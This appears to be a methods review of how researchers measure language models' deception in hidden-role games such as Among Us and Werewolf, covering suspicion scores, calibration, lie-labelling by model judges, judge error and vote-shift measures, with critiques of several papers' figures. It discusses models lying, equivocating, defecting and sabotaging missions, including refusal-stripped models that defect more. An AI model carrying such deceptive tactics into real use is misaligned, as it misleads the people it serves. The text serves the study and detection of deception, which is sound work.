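A suspicion report taken after a discussion partly reflects who accused whom, because players who can't see anyone's role may reasonably believe someone they trust. A crewmate's score can therefore depend on whether they listened to a good detective or a good liar. A report taken before the discussion is better evidence of what the player worked out alone, at least at the first meeting.

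Yang and colleagues also showed each model its earlier rating when asking for the change in rating, which may have anchored the answer. Asking for a new rating without showing the earlier one would avoid this, but the model might then reassess the whole game, and the difference between the two ratings would no longer isolate the effect of one message.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, with 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate:

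Brier score = (1/k) × Σ (bⱼ − yⱼ)²

Here k is the number of other players, bⱼ is the suspicion of player j, and yⱼ is 1 if that player is an impostor and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose a crewmate faces one impostor and three other crewmates, and assigns 0.7 to the impostor and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to the others. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, and their average is 0.05. A crewmate who knows nothing and gives everyone 0.25 scores 0.19. The score penalises confident errors heavily, so a crewmate who gives 0.9 to an innocent player and 0.1 to everyone else, including the impostor, scores 0.41.

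Detection skill in AmongUs-X is 1 minus this score. Because the score for knowing nothing varies with the number of impostors, raw scores from different game sizes aren't comparable. The Brier skill score corrects for this:

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score for knowing nothing)

The score is 1 for perfect knowledge, 0 for no knowledge, and negative for results worse than no knowledge. For the self-play results by game size in the previous section, it is 0.31 and 0.27 in the games with one impostor, and −0.05 and −0.01 in the games with two.

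Agarwal and colleagues found Brier scores between 0.26 and 0.29 for observers' suspicions of statements. These are worse than the 0.25 observers would have scored by answering 0.5 every time, or the score of about 0.20 from always answering 0.72, the share of deceptive statements. The suspicions were therefore poor as probabilities, but they ranked statements slightly better than chance. The area under the ROC curve was 0.55–0.58, meaning that a deceptive statement drew more suspicion than an honest one in 55–58% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

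Agarwal and colleagues conclude that longer interaction makes liars easier to detect, but the figures in their paper conflict. In their best-known result, average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in early rounds to over 60% at the end, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed near 44–46%. This widening gap would support their conclusion. Averaged over all statements, however, the doctor was the most suspected role, at 60.8%, which can't be right if suspicion of the doctor stayed near 45%. At the end of the game, villagers' average suspicion of werewolves was 46.0%, lower than their suspicion of the seer (53.7%) or the doctor (51.7%).

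Games had 2.6 votes on average, so the last rounds come only from the longer games, which may differ from the rest. This also weakens the comparison between rounds. An experimenter can avoid the problem by following the same games from the first round to a fixed later one.

The running suspicion scores also give the latest statement more weight than all earlier ones combined. At each new statement, the software computes 0.7 times the latest suspicion plus 0.3 times the previous score. If a player's score is 0.5 and an observer rates the next statement 0.9, the score rises to 0.78. A harmless remark rated 0.2 then lowers it to 0.37, below the original 0.5.

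### Calibration, and the claim for AmongUs-X

Suspicions are well calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the players who receive a suspicion of 0.7 are impostors. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the experimenter sorts the suspicions into bins, takes the absolute difference between the average suspicion and the share of impostors in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of suspicions. Suppose players state a suspicion of 0.1 in 100 cases, 20 of them about impostors, and 0.8 in 50 cases, 30 of them about impostors. The differences are 0.1 and 0.2, and their weighted average is about 0.13.

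Good calibration doesn't imply good detection. A crewmate who always rates each other player's probability of being an impostor as the share of impostors among those players is perfectly calibrated but can't tell impostors from crewmates.

Mirakhor concludes that the models' suspicions in AmongUs-X are well calibrated. The claim is based on cross-play, where the calibration error was only 0.009 for stated suspicions and 0.012 for token probabilities. But in the table behind these figures, only 2–6% of each model's predictions concern an actual impostor. This is impossible under the rules if the predictions are about living players, because impostors always make up at least 20% of the other living players a crewmate faces in these games. In self-play the share was about 29%, as expected from the four game sizes.

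The Brier scores are also inconsistent. The table gives every model a score between 0.01 and 0.03, but Mirakhor's text gives pooled scores of 0.190 for matches within a model family and 0.192 for matches across families, which are too high to be averages of scores in that range.

The most likely explanation is that the cross-play data contain many superfluous entries. Under the same rules, the open-weight models produced about 60 predictions per game in self-play and about 620 in cross-play. Predictions about actual impostors hardly changed, at roughly 17 per game in self-play and 15 in cross-play, so almost all the extra predictions were about non-impostors. If those extra entries were trivially correct zeros, they would have diluted the errors about twelvefold. Multiplying by twelve raises the table's average Brier score from 0.016 to about 0.2, close to the pooled 0.19, and the calibration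 error from 0.009 to about 0.11, close to the 0.106 in self-play. This is a reconstruction from published totals, and only the raw data could confirm it.

Mirakhor attributes the larger calibration errors in self-play to small samples, but the samples were too large to explain them. The pooled errors were 0.106 for stated suspicions and 0.273 for token probabilities. With 78,838 predictions in 15 bins, chance alone would produce an error below 0.01, or about 0.04 if each of the 1,320 games counted as a single prediction. Mirakhor also writes that the pooled self-play results stay within 0.02 of perfect calibration in every bin. This contradicts the reported errors, because the average gap can't be 0.106 if no gap exceeds 0.02.

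The claim of good calibration is therefore unsupported for cross-play, and the self-play data contradict it. In self-play, stated suspicions differed from the true frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average, and token probabilities by about 27. The error for stated suspicions ranged widely across models, from 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 18.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a suspicion of 0.7 can correspond to different true frequencies depending on the model.

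The detection scores are less affected. In cross-play they range from about 0.76 to 0.88, equivalent to Brier scores of 0.12–0.24, so they don't seem to include the superfluous entries. The Brier score is also still a fair way to compare detection when suspicions are poorly calibrated, because it already penalises poor calibration.

### Agreement with expert votes

An experimenter can compare votes with those of skilled humans instead of with the true roles. An expert's vote takes account of what players could know at the time, so a villager who votes for an innocent player on good evidence loses no points if the expert did the same.

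Bauer placed models in late-game situations from Secret Hitler games between experienced players. In this game, players vote Yes or No on a proposed government. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the expert's vote 59.7% of the time, and simple rule-based agents agreed 86.7% of the time. The rule for liberal agents is to vote Yes every time, so their agreement equals the share of Yes votes among the liberal experts and involves no detection.

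Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the experts vote Yes 85% of the time. An agent that always votes Yes agrees with them in 85% of cases, but chance agreement is also 85%, so its kappa is 0. A model that votes Yes at random 60% of the time would agree in 57% of cases, again with a kappa of 0. The published percentages therefore don't show that either Llama or the rule-based agents judged governments well. With the experts' actual share of Yes votes, we could calculate how much of the agreement is chance.

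Song and colleagues use votes to eliminate a player, which offer more options and so make agreement by chance less likely. Their evaluation, WereAlign, uses more than 80 televised Werewolf games. It puts the model in the position of the winning side's most valuable player and checks whether the model votes for the same target as that player. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp chose the same target most often, in 78% of cases, and GPT-oss-20B least often, in 26%.

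Using winners' votes as the standard has drawbacks. A winning player may have voted badly and been lucky, and two different votes may both be reasonable. The models also receive only public information, so they can't reproduce the reasoning of a seer who voted on a private finding. When the werewolves win, the vote to match is a werewolf's, which may well target a villager. Agreement then reflects werewolf strategy rather than detection, so those cases need a separate score.

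WereAlign also asks the models which players belong to the opposing side and checks the answers against the true roles. These scores can differ considerably from a model's agreement with a good player's votes, so vote agreement is a poor substitute for asking a model to name its opponents. DeepSeek-R1 matched 64% of the votes but scored only 0.43 on naming opponents, while GPT-5 Nano matched 36% and scored 0.50.

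## Counting lies with rules and with a model as judge

Votes and suspicions mainly measure the players who are looking for the deceivers. To measure the deceivers, many experimenters count their lies. A person or program has to decide which statements are lies, and the count depends heavily on how they decide.

### Choosing what to label

The experimenter first has to choose a unit to count, which can be a single claim, a statement, a turn or a whole game. The statement "I was in Admin, and Red followed me in" contains two claims. If the speaker was in Admin but Red was elsewhere, the second claim is false, which makes the whole statement false. The lie rate is then 50% when counting claims and 100% when counting statements.

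The labels also depend on the judge's input. A judge that gets only the public messages has to guess who is lying. The true roles and events let it spot false claims, and the player's private reasoning may show whether a false claim was deliberate.

A yes-or-no label for false assertions misses omission and equivocation. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much finer scheme for Avalon, with 37 tactics that include half-truths, truthful misdirection and hard lying. But it lists honest mistakes under assertions "known to be false", even though the speaker doesn't know they are false. Players were mostly assigned a tactic before a model wrote the dialogue, so the labels mostly record instructions. They are useful for training a detector but don't show how often models choose to lie.

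The crudest rule labels each statement by the speaker's role. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) defines everything a mafioso says as a lie. This needs no judge, but it counts even "Let's hear from everyone" as a lie when a mafioso says it.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, show what role labels pick up instead. They studied 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. A simple text classifier told the werewolves' statements from ordinary villagers' with 88% accuracy. But it also told the good side's special roles, such as the seer and the witch, from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy, and neither of those groups belongs to the deceiving side. Players with different jobs talk differently, so a classifier can recognise a role without recognising a lie. (Statements from one game could appear in both the training and the test data,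 which may have inflated both figures.)

Counting telltale words is also risky. In the same games, werewolves scored higher than villagers on a dictionary of emotional language, but the difference came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". When Cui and colleagues removed it, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary hits per 100 words. The dictionary scores also correlated at only 0.16 with human ratings of how emotional the statements were.

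### Four ways to label

Three groups ran their own games and labelled what the players said: Golechha and Garriga-Alonso; Agarwal and colleagues; and Yuan, Song and colleagues in *QUACK* (2026). Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, in *Telling FIBS* (2026), labelled statements from new games in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us software. They needed examples of lies and honest statements to train probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

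| | Unit | Who decides | Based on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | Every game step, including moves | GPT-4o-mini | The player's context and full output | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Every public statement | The speaker | Its own role and reasoning | Deceptive or not, and what type |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | One statement in a meeting | Qwen3-235B, in two passes | The statement and what the player really knew | Lie or honest |
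| Yuan and colleagues | Every claim within a message | Fixed rules, after GPT-5.5 has extracted the claim | The log of movements and events | One of five verdicts, such as true, false or unverifiable |

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had GPT-4o-mini score each step of 400 games from 1 to 10 for lying and, separately, for deception. Few scores fell between 3 and 7, so the scale worked mostly as a yes-or-no label. This makes an average score misleading. An average of 4 could mean that a third of the steps scored 10 and the rest scored 1, rather than that there was mild dishonesty throughout. The share of steps scoring above a fixed threshold is clearer.

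Scoring every step also lowers the lie rate. In the game data used to test the probes, 77% of the steps involved no speech. If half of the remaining 23% were lies, the lie rate would be 50% per statement but only 11.5% per step.

In Agarwal and colleagues' Werewolf games, the speaker privately marks each of its statements as honest or deceptive. The speaker has the best access to its own reasons, but it also decides what counts as deceptive. A seer who holds back a finding may call that deception, and so may a villager who hedges. As a result, the labels barely distinguish werewolves from villagers (76% against 71%), and the gap is smaller than its standard error of about six points.

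The overall rate is also unclear. According to the abstract, werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, but the rate in the results section is 69.4% for all speakers. The counts by role add up to 235 deceptive statements out of 324 (73%), while the counts by type add up to 284 out of 710 (40%). The totals don't fit the design either, since 100 games with the reported average of 32.4 statements should give 3,240. The figures may come from different subsets of the games.

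The types of deception are more informative than the rate. Speakers classed 45% of their deceptive statements as omissions and 10% as fabrications. In Agarwal and colleagues' table, listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions and 40.1% of fabrications, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that listeners miss omissions and catch fabrications.

Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. Because belief is hard to establish, they mostly use statements that contradict something in the model's own prompt. Their judge labels each statement in two passes, and they keep only those on which the passes agree. They also drop statements that the judge labels misleading but not false.

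One published example shows how narrow this is. An impostor who has just killed another player plans, in its private reasoning, to make "a concise and misleading statement". It then suggests that everyone discuss which tasks they finished and who was where. The judge labelled the suggestion honest. The suggestion asserts nothing false, but its aim is to mislead, so it would count as deception under Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's definition.

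Crewmates lied so rarely that Hollinsworth and colleagues had to produce all 1,616 crewmate lies by replaying real situations and instructing the same model to assert a specific falsehood. Honest impostor statements were also scarce, and 1,303 of the 1,616 came from instructions to tell the truth or confess. The finished set contains equal numbers of lies and honest statements for each side, so it can't be used to estimate how often models lie in ordinary play.

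### Checking claims against the game log

When the game software records where everyone was, no judge has to decide whether a claim about who was in a room is true, but somebody still has to extract the claim from free text.

Yuan and colleagues describe a full procedure for counting lies in a game similar to Among Us, with five crewmates and one impostor. GPT-5.5 first breaks each message into claims about locations, sightings, activities, accusations and defences. Fixed rules then compare each claim with a record of where everybody was at every moment. The rules label each claim as true, false, right activity but wrong room, nearly right, or unverifiable.

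Suppose a player says, "I was in Admin the whole time and saw Green in Storage." The program checks the two claims separately. If the player was in Admin for only part of that period, the first claim is nearly right. The second claim is true only if the player and Green could see each other in Storage at the time, so it can be false even if Green was there.

A false claim isn't necessarily a lie. In 270 games among three leading models, even the most accurate model got 15.1% of its checkable claims about locations wrong. Yuan and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, though some may be alibis invented by impostors rather than rooms misremembered by crewmates.

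Two comparisons can help separate lies from mistakes. The experimenter can check a claim against the player's prompt as well as the log, since a player who repeats an outdated note is wrong but not lying. The experimenter can also use the crewmates' error rate as a baseline. If crewmates get 15% of their location claims wrong and impostors 25%, the extra 10 percentage points are a rough estimate of the impostors' deliberate falsehoods. This assumes that both sides make honest mistakes equally often, which may not hold if impostors move around more and so have more to remember.

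Researchers can also use logs to check whether players do what they said they would. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses a sustainability game without hidden roles, in which models announce their next move. The announcement didn't match the move in 44% of cases when the rules forbade lying and in 65% when they allowed it. A mismatch doesn't prove that the model lied, though, because it may have changed its plan after the announcement.

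A log check can't catch equivocation. An impostor who says "I was around, but I didn't notice much" makes no claim that the program can test. A model could therefore lower its lie rate by being vaguer, so reports of lie rates from logs should include the share of statements that contained a checkable claim.

### Judge error and rare lies

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly overstate how often a rare event happens. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real lies that it flags (a different quantity from the d′ of the previous section), and specificity is the share of honest statements that it leaves unflagged. If the true lie rate is p, then

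Observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of lies and 90% of true statements. If impostors lie in 30% of their statements, the judge labels 0.27 + 0.07, or 34%, as lies, which is close to the true rate. If crewmates lie in 2% of theirs, it labels 0.018 + 0.098, or 11.6%, as lies, almost six times the true rate. Impostors therefore appear to lie about three times as often as crewmates, when they actually lie 15 times as often.

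The individual labels are even less reliable than the rate. Among 1,000 crewmate statements, the judge flags 116, and only 18 of those 116 are lies. Anyone who reads the flagged statements to learn how crewmates lie will mostly read honest ones.

If the experimenter knows the judge's accuracy, they can work backwards:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

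For the crewmates, this gives (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.02, the correct rate. But when lies are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the experimenter assumed a specificity of 92% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 4.4%, more than double the true rate. Measuring specificity with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 statements known to be honest. With only 100, the standard error is three points, which is larger than the lie rate. If the formula gives a negative rate, the assumed specificity is too low or the sample is too small.

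Requiring two passes to agree can help a lot. If the passes made independent errors, both would flag about 16 of the 20 crewmate lies and only 10 of the 980 honest statements, so 62% of the doubly flagged statements would be lies, compared with 16% with one pass. However, the passes would disagree on 18% of all statements, and the experimenter would lose those. Two passes by the same model also probably share many mistakes, such as misapplying the same rule of the game.

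Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74% of the labels in their whole dataset are wrong, using another model, Claude Fable 5, as the standard. That is a good result, but they had already removed the doubtful cases, so we shouldn't expect the same error rate from a judge that has to label every statement in a game.

### Judges that know the role

A judge model often needs the player's role, for example to determine whether "I'm the detective" is a lie. But the role can also bias how the model labels other statements. It may label "I didn't see anything" as evasive when an impostor says it and honest when a crewmate does.

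Suppose that both sides lie in 5% of their statements and the judge catches 90% of the lies on each side, but it wrongly flags 20% of the impostors' honest statements and only 2% of the crewmates'. The formula then gives a reported lie rate of 23.5% for impostors and 6.4% for crewmates, although the true rates are equal. Correcting these figures requires a separate specificity for each role.

A simple test is to give the judge each statement twice, once with the speaker's role reversed, and count how often the label changes. The statements should be ones whose truth doesn't depend on the role, such as "I was in Medbay."

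The problem is worse if the judge labels only one side. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us in Minecraft with six crewmates and two impostors. A model judge knew each player's role and tagged 23 kinds of deceptive act, but only when impostors performed them. One kind is "blend-in wandering". Crewmates also wander, and without a count of how often they do, nobody can tell how much of the impostors' wandering was a disguise.

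### Checking the judge against people

Experimenters usually validate a model judge by having people label a sample of the statements it judged. When lies are rare, the sample has to be large or include extra statements that are likely to be lies.

Milkowski and Weninger used Google's Gemini to classify deceptive statements from 1,100 games of Among Us, all played by Llama 3.2. Gemini labelled 91.2% of the statements equivocation, 2.2% falsification and 0.7% concealment, with the rest missing or unclassifiable. On a sample of 50 statements, two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Gemini's labels matched the humans' 86% of the time.

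At a rate of 2.2%, a sample of 50 contains about one falsification, so the check can't show whether Gemini labels outright lies correctly. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full results, two coders assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree in about 84% of cases, so 86% agreement would be hardly better than chance.

The low rate of falsification is also sensitive to judging errors. If the judge wrongly put 2% of the other statements into that category, those mistakes would account for almost the whole figure. The published categories also include none for honest statements. If Gemini had to choose among them for every message, it would have labeled ordinary vague talk as equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger's finding that models mislead by being vague instead of lying outright may well be right, but 91% isn't a reliable estimate of how often they do so.

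The choice of agreement measure matters too. Ahn and colleagues report a human–judge agreement of 0.709, which they call Cohen's kappa in one place and a Spearman correlation in another. Kappa measures whether two raters give the same items the same labels, while a Spearman correlation measures only whether they rank things in the same order. If the correlation compares the number of tagged statements per game, it can be high even when the judge tags the wrong statements, as long as the judge tags more of them in games where people also tag more.

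High agreement between raters also doesn't prove that a label measures what its name suggests. Three people who rated statements from Cui and colleagues' Werewolf games agreed closely on scales such as "overcompensation", and werewolves scored higher on several of them. But nobody checked whether the statements were true, so the ratings only describe how the players spoke. Scores can also depend on how the instructions are worded. When Cui and colleagues reworded them for a model rater, between 8 and 53 of 200 scores changed, depending on the scale.

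### Counts grow with the length of the game

A player who survives longer makes more statements, so they have more chances to lie. Suppose two impostors each make three statements per meeting and lie in 20% of them. If one is ejected after two meetings and the other lasts five, the first tells 1.2 lies on average and the second tells 3. Comparing these counts would suggest that lying helps an impostor survive, but the second impostor told more lies only because they survived longer.

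Milkowski and Weninger found that games with more ejections contained more equivocation, with a correlation of 0.57, which they interpret as a response to social pressure. But every ejection requires a meeting, and every meeting produces more statements, so the correlation would appear even if players were equally vague under all conditions. The rate of equivocation per statement would show whether pressure made them vaguer.

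Harmless chatter lowers the rate of lies per statement. An impostor who tells two lies in ten statements has a rate of 20%, while one who tells two in twenty has a rate of 10%. It's best to report both this rate and the number of lies per meeting. Comparing only first meetings also helps, since that includes players who are ejected early.

### Lying often and deceiving well

The main limit of lie counts is that they measure how often a model lies, which is weak evidence of how well it deceives. A clumsy impostor may need ten lies where a skilled one needs a single well-timed remark. In the Mini-Mafia game with Bob and Diana, Bob won with almost no lies.

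Lie counts in most hidden-role games don't measure how willing a model is to deceive, because the software assigns the deceiving role and the rules reward playing it well. The counts are even harder to interpret when the game offers players a menu of ready-made lies.

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) separates willingness to deceive from skill at deceiving by letting players choose whether to deceive. Before each of three missions, the five players secretly decide whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors know who the other defectors are and earn a bonus for sabotaging the mission without being caught. The rules are the same in all ten settings, which include a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. Willingness is the share of missions on which a model defects, and skill is how often it comes out ahead when it defects.

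In over 1,000 games with 12 models, deceiving more often did not mean deceiving more successfully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected least, on only 5% of missions, but was the most successful defector, winning nearly half its games in that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected on 80% of missions and was less successful. A ranking by frequency of deception would put Gemini first and Claude last.

The estimate of Claude's skill is uncertain. Each model played at least 30 games in each setting, or about 900 missions, so a 5% defection rate could mean as few as 45 defections. With so few, a success rate of 45% has a 95% interval of roughly 30–60%. Over 90% of Claude's defections came from two settings, the fantasy quest and a criminal gang, and in the gang the moral roles are reversed. The result may therefore reflect those settings more than Claude's skill in a hospital or an insurance company. A fair comparison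 of skill would also assign some defectors at random, because a model that chooses when to defect can pick favourable moments.

Olson and colleagues also tested versions of open models from which they had removed the tendency to refuse requests. Some of these defected much more often, and as a group they shifted towards direct falsehoods and omissions, but they were worse at achieving their goals. This shows that a model can deceive more often while becoming less successful. It doesn't prove that blunt lies backfire, because the modification may have damaged the models in other ways.

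Outright lies were rare among the unmodified models. A GPT-4o judge, which agreed well with people on 100 test cases (kappa above 0.8), classified each defector's discussion by its main type of deception. False statements made up at most 9% of any model's successful deceptions, and most models had none. The models mainly steered the conversation or shifted blame, so a strict lie count would have missed most of what the defectors did.

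It is harder to tell whether lying more helps a player win. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, the numbers of falsifications, concealments and equivocations did not predict who won. But impostors may lie most when they're already under suspicion, and suspected impostors tend to lose. Lying could therefore improve their chances and still show no link with winning. All players also used the same model, so the games can't show whether better deceivers lie more or less often.

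Ahn and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation (−0.017) between the number of false alibis and winning over 192 games. The acts most closely linked to winning were killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing after a kill (0.41). These correlations partly follow from the game's rules, because both acts require a kill and killing crewmates is one way for an impostor to win.

The same act can look helpful or useless depending on what is compared. Pretending to do a task had a correlation of −0.07 with winning across those 192 games. In a second experiment, Ahn and colleagues compared the three best and three worst impostors out of twelve models and found a correlation of +0.72 between a model's rate of fake tasks and its win rate. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and picking the extremes tends to inflate it. The better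 models may also have faked tasks more because they were better at the game in general. Across all twelve, models that won more often as impostors also won more often as crewmates.

To connect a particular lie with deceptive skill, the experimenter has to know whether a listener believed it, which requires evidence from the listener.

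## Measuring whether the deceiver changed anyone's mind

The most direct evidence that a lie worked is a change in what the listeners think of the liar. In AmongUs-X, players report their suspicions and intended votes before and after each discussion, so changes in both can be measured. Other experiments use the votes alone, or ask a model that took no part in the game. However, the deceiver causes only some of these changes, since players change their minds for many reasons.

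### Suspicion change

Suspicion change is the average drop in the majority side's suspicion of a deceiver over a discussion:

Suspicion change = (1/k) × Σ (beforeⱼ − afterⱼ)

Here k is the number of living crewmates who gave both reports, and beforeⱼ and afterⱼ are crewmate j's suspicions of the impostor. A positive value means that suspicion of the impostor fell.

Suppose Red is the only impostor and four crewmates are alive. Blue says Red was near the body. Red gives an alibi and accuses Blue.

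| Crewmate | Suspicion of Red before | Suspicion of Red after | Change | Intended vote before | Intended vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Red | Red |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | Red | Blue |
| Pink | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Skip | Blue |
| White | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Skip | Skip |

The suspicion change is only +0.05 because Blue's growing suspicion offsets most of the drop in the others' suspicion. But Red, Green and Pink now have enough votes to eject Blue, so a small average change was enough to decide the meeting.

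The measure also penalises impostors who have already hidden well. Pink's suspicion started at 0.2, so Red could gain at most 0.2 from Pink but could lose 0.8. An impostor whom nobody suspects can only score zero or below, even though maintaining a false belief is also a form of deception. It therefore helps to report suspicion after the discussion as well as the change.

### Shifts in intended votes

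Mirakhor also measures how far a discussion moves the group's intended votes. The measure, called social influence, leaves out the speaker, averages everyone else's intentions before (P) and after (Q), and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

JSD = ½ × Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over all the options, including skipping. The result is 0 if the intentions didn't change and 1 if the two distributions have no option in common. In the example, the crewmates' intentions go from 50% Red and 50% skip to 25% Red, 50% Blue and 25% skip, which gives a divergence of 0.31.

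Social influence doesn't account for direction, so a group that turns on the impostor counts as heavily influenced by the impostor. In AmongUs-X self-play, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 31B had by far the highest social influence as impostors, at 0.41–0.42, but also the three worst suspicion changes. Mirakhor describes such models as persuasive in general but not in their own defence. A simpler explanation is that the crewmates switched their votes to the impostors.

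Mirakhor's signed version is positive if the share of votes for true impostors rose and negative if it fell. Red's score becomes −0.31, which is a success for an impostor. But the sign depends only on the impostors' share, even if that share barely moved. If a group's votes go from 30% Red, 20% Blue and 50% skip to 31% Red, 50% Blue and 19% skip, the signed score is +0.10, even though 30 of the 31 percentage points that moved went to Blue, who is innocent.

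More seriously, the formula doesn't isolate what one speaker did. It compares the start of the meeting with the end, and it scores everyone at the meeting from mostly the same votes. Suppose White never spoke and Red intended to vote for Blue throughout. White's score leaves out White's intentions and includes Red's, which gives a divergence of 0.25, so White gets most of Red's score without speaking.

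*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* measures the direction of influence better. Its software records whom each message is meant to help or harm, then checks whether the other players' later votes and accusations shifted in that direction. Red would therefore get credit for turning the group against Blue. The paper describes the result as a causal effect of the message, but the votes might have shifted the same way without it.

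### The effect of a single speech

Measuring players' voting intentions immediately before and after one speech removes most other influences. *Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024) does this in a seven-player Werewolf game with a Sheriff, who speaks last each day and recommends a vote. Just before the Sheriff speaks, the software collects a trial vote from every other player. The paper's measure, decision change, is the share of these players who switch to the Sheriff's target between the trial vote and the real one. If Red had been the Sheriff and the table had covered only Red's closing speech, Green and Pink would count as having switched, and decision change would be 2/4.

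Du and Zhang tested eight models as Sheriff for 30 games each, with GLM-3 as all the other players. Decision change ranged from 0.04 for Yi-34B to 0.15 for Mistral 7B. They also computed a trust ratio, which divides the other players' average trust in the Sheriff by their average trust in one another. Mistral 7B had the lowest ratio, 0.82, despite its high decision change. GLM-4 had the highest ratio, 1.17, but a decision change of only 0.11. Being trusted is evidently not the same as changing votes, although with 30 games per model, the differences in decision change may be partly chance.

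Two corrections would improve decision change. It can't count players who already agreed with the Sheriff, so a Sheriff who shares the majority's view can only score low. Dividing by the number who disagreed beforehand fixes this. Some players would also change their vote if simply asked twice, so experiments need a second trial vote with no speech in between to measure how many.

Most of these speeches were honest, since five of the seven players belong to the village. Only the games with a werewolf as Sheriff are relevant to deception. Du and Zhang found that every model had poor influence in that role, which they attribute to the werewolves' smaller numbers. Listeners with any ability to detect werewolves would also trust them less on average.

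Influence also depends on the listeners. When eight students each played five games with six GLM-3 players, the trust ratio was higher than in games among models only (1.34 versus 1.05), but decision change was lower (0.08 versus 0.13).

Foaster, which developed another Werewolf benchmark, logged voting intentions after every message in one published game. Four villagers played by Gemini 2.5 Pro faced two wolves, Nina and Mona, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The log shows how willing each villager was to eliminate Nina. A message's vote swing is the average change in this willingness from just before the message to just after.

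The largest increase followed a message in which Bob, a villager, committed to voting for Nina. Hugo's willingness to vote for her rose from 73% to 85%, and Liam's from 70% to 80%. Bob's own rose from 65% to 85%, but this should not count because he had presumably decided before speaking.

When Nina and Mona defended themselves, Hugo's willingness fell from 75% to 73% and Liam's from 75% to 70%, while Bob's hardly moved. These swings suggest that the defences helped the wolves slightly, but Foaster says that the near-identical defences began to erode the wolves' position. Both readings could be right, since Bob used the similarity against Nina in the next round. A swing measured right after a message captures only its immediate effect.

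### Influence inferred from votes

Most games have no record of intentions, so researchers try to infer influence from the votes. Foaster defines manipulation success as the share of day votes in which the village eliminates a villager while the model plays the wolves. Each game has two wolves and four villagers, including a seer and a witch.

GPT-5 scored about 93% on the first and second days. On the first day, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 60%, Kimi K2 53%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 50%, GPT-5 Mini 41%, Qwen3 40% and GPT-OSS 14%.

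These "manipulation success" scores are easier to interpret against a chance baseline. If the wolves killed someone during the first night, two wolves and three villagers remain, and eliminating a player at random removes a villager 60% of the time. If the witch saved the victim, the figure is 67%. The baseline is higher still if the villagers vote at random but the wolves vote together against a villager. Only GPT-5 clearly exceeded the chance baseline. Villagers facing most of the other models eliminated wolves more often than chance would predict. A score of 50% is therefore below chance and closer to a failure than a success.

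Each model played about 30 games as the wolves, five against each of six opponents. GPT-5's 93% therefore has an interval of roughly 79–98%, well above 67%. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash overlap almost completely.

Foaster interprets the other models' lower scores on the second day as a failure to sustain their deception, but the baseline also changes between days. A random elimination removes a villager half the time when two wolves and two villagers are left, and three-quarters of the time when one wolf and three villagers are left. Like vote accuracy, this comparison needs a separate baseline for each vote.

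A score far above chance doesn't prove that the wolves persuaded anyone. Foaster describes Grok 4 Fast's wolves as keeping a low profile and profiting from the villagers' own mistakes. The score counts a villager eliminated through such a mistake the same as one eliminated after a wolf's false accusation.

Another approach treats the votes as a network, with an arrow from each voter to the player they voted for. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* applies this to The Impostor Game, where three of four players receive the same word and the fourth receives a related one. Everyone describes their word and then votes on who the impostor is. Over 90,720 games with nine models, a player's centrality in the voting network correlated at about 0.87 with "coalition efficiency", Fu's measure of realised influence.

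A central position in the network doesn't show who led whom. If three players vote for the fourth, they occupy the same position whether one of them persuaded the other two or all three reached the same conclusion independently. To identify a leader, the experimenter needs to know the order in which the players formed their intentions. Also, if centrality and coalition efficiency are computed from the same votes, part of the correlation between them comes from that shared data.

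Playing more games doesn't add data points to correlations across models, which have only one per model. Models that detected impostors more accurately tended to have better outcomes, but the correlation of 0.61 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17). A large number of games is more useful for measuring small effects within the game, such as that of speaking order. Speaking in the middle or late lowered an impostor's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is a good reason to randomise the order.

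### Why suspicion of a true impostor should rise

In AmongUs-X self-play, all 21 models had a negative average suspicion change as impostors, meaning that crewmates typically left a meeting more suspicious of the impostor than when it began. The averages ranged from −0.167 for Gemma 4 31B to −0.005 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

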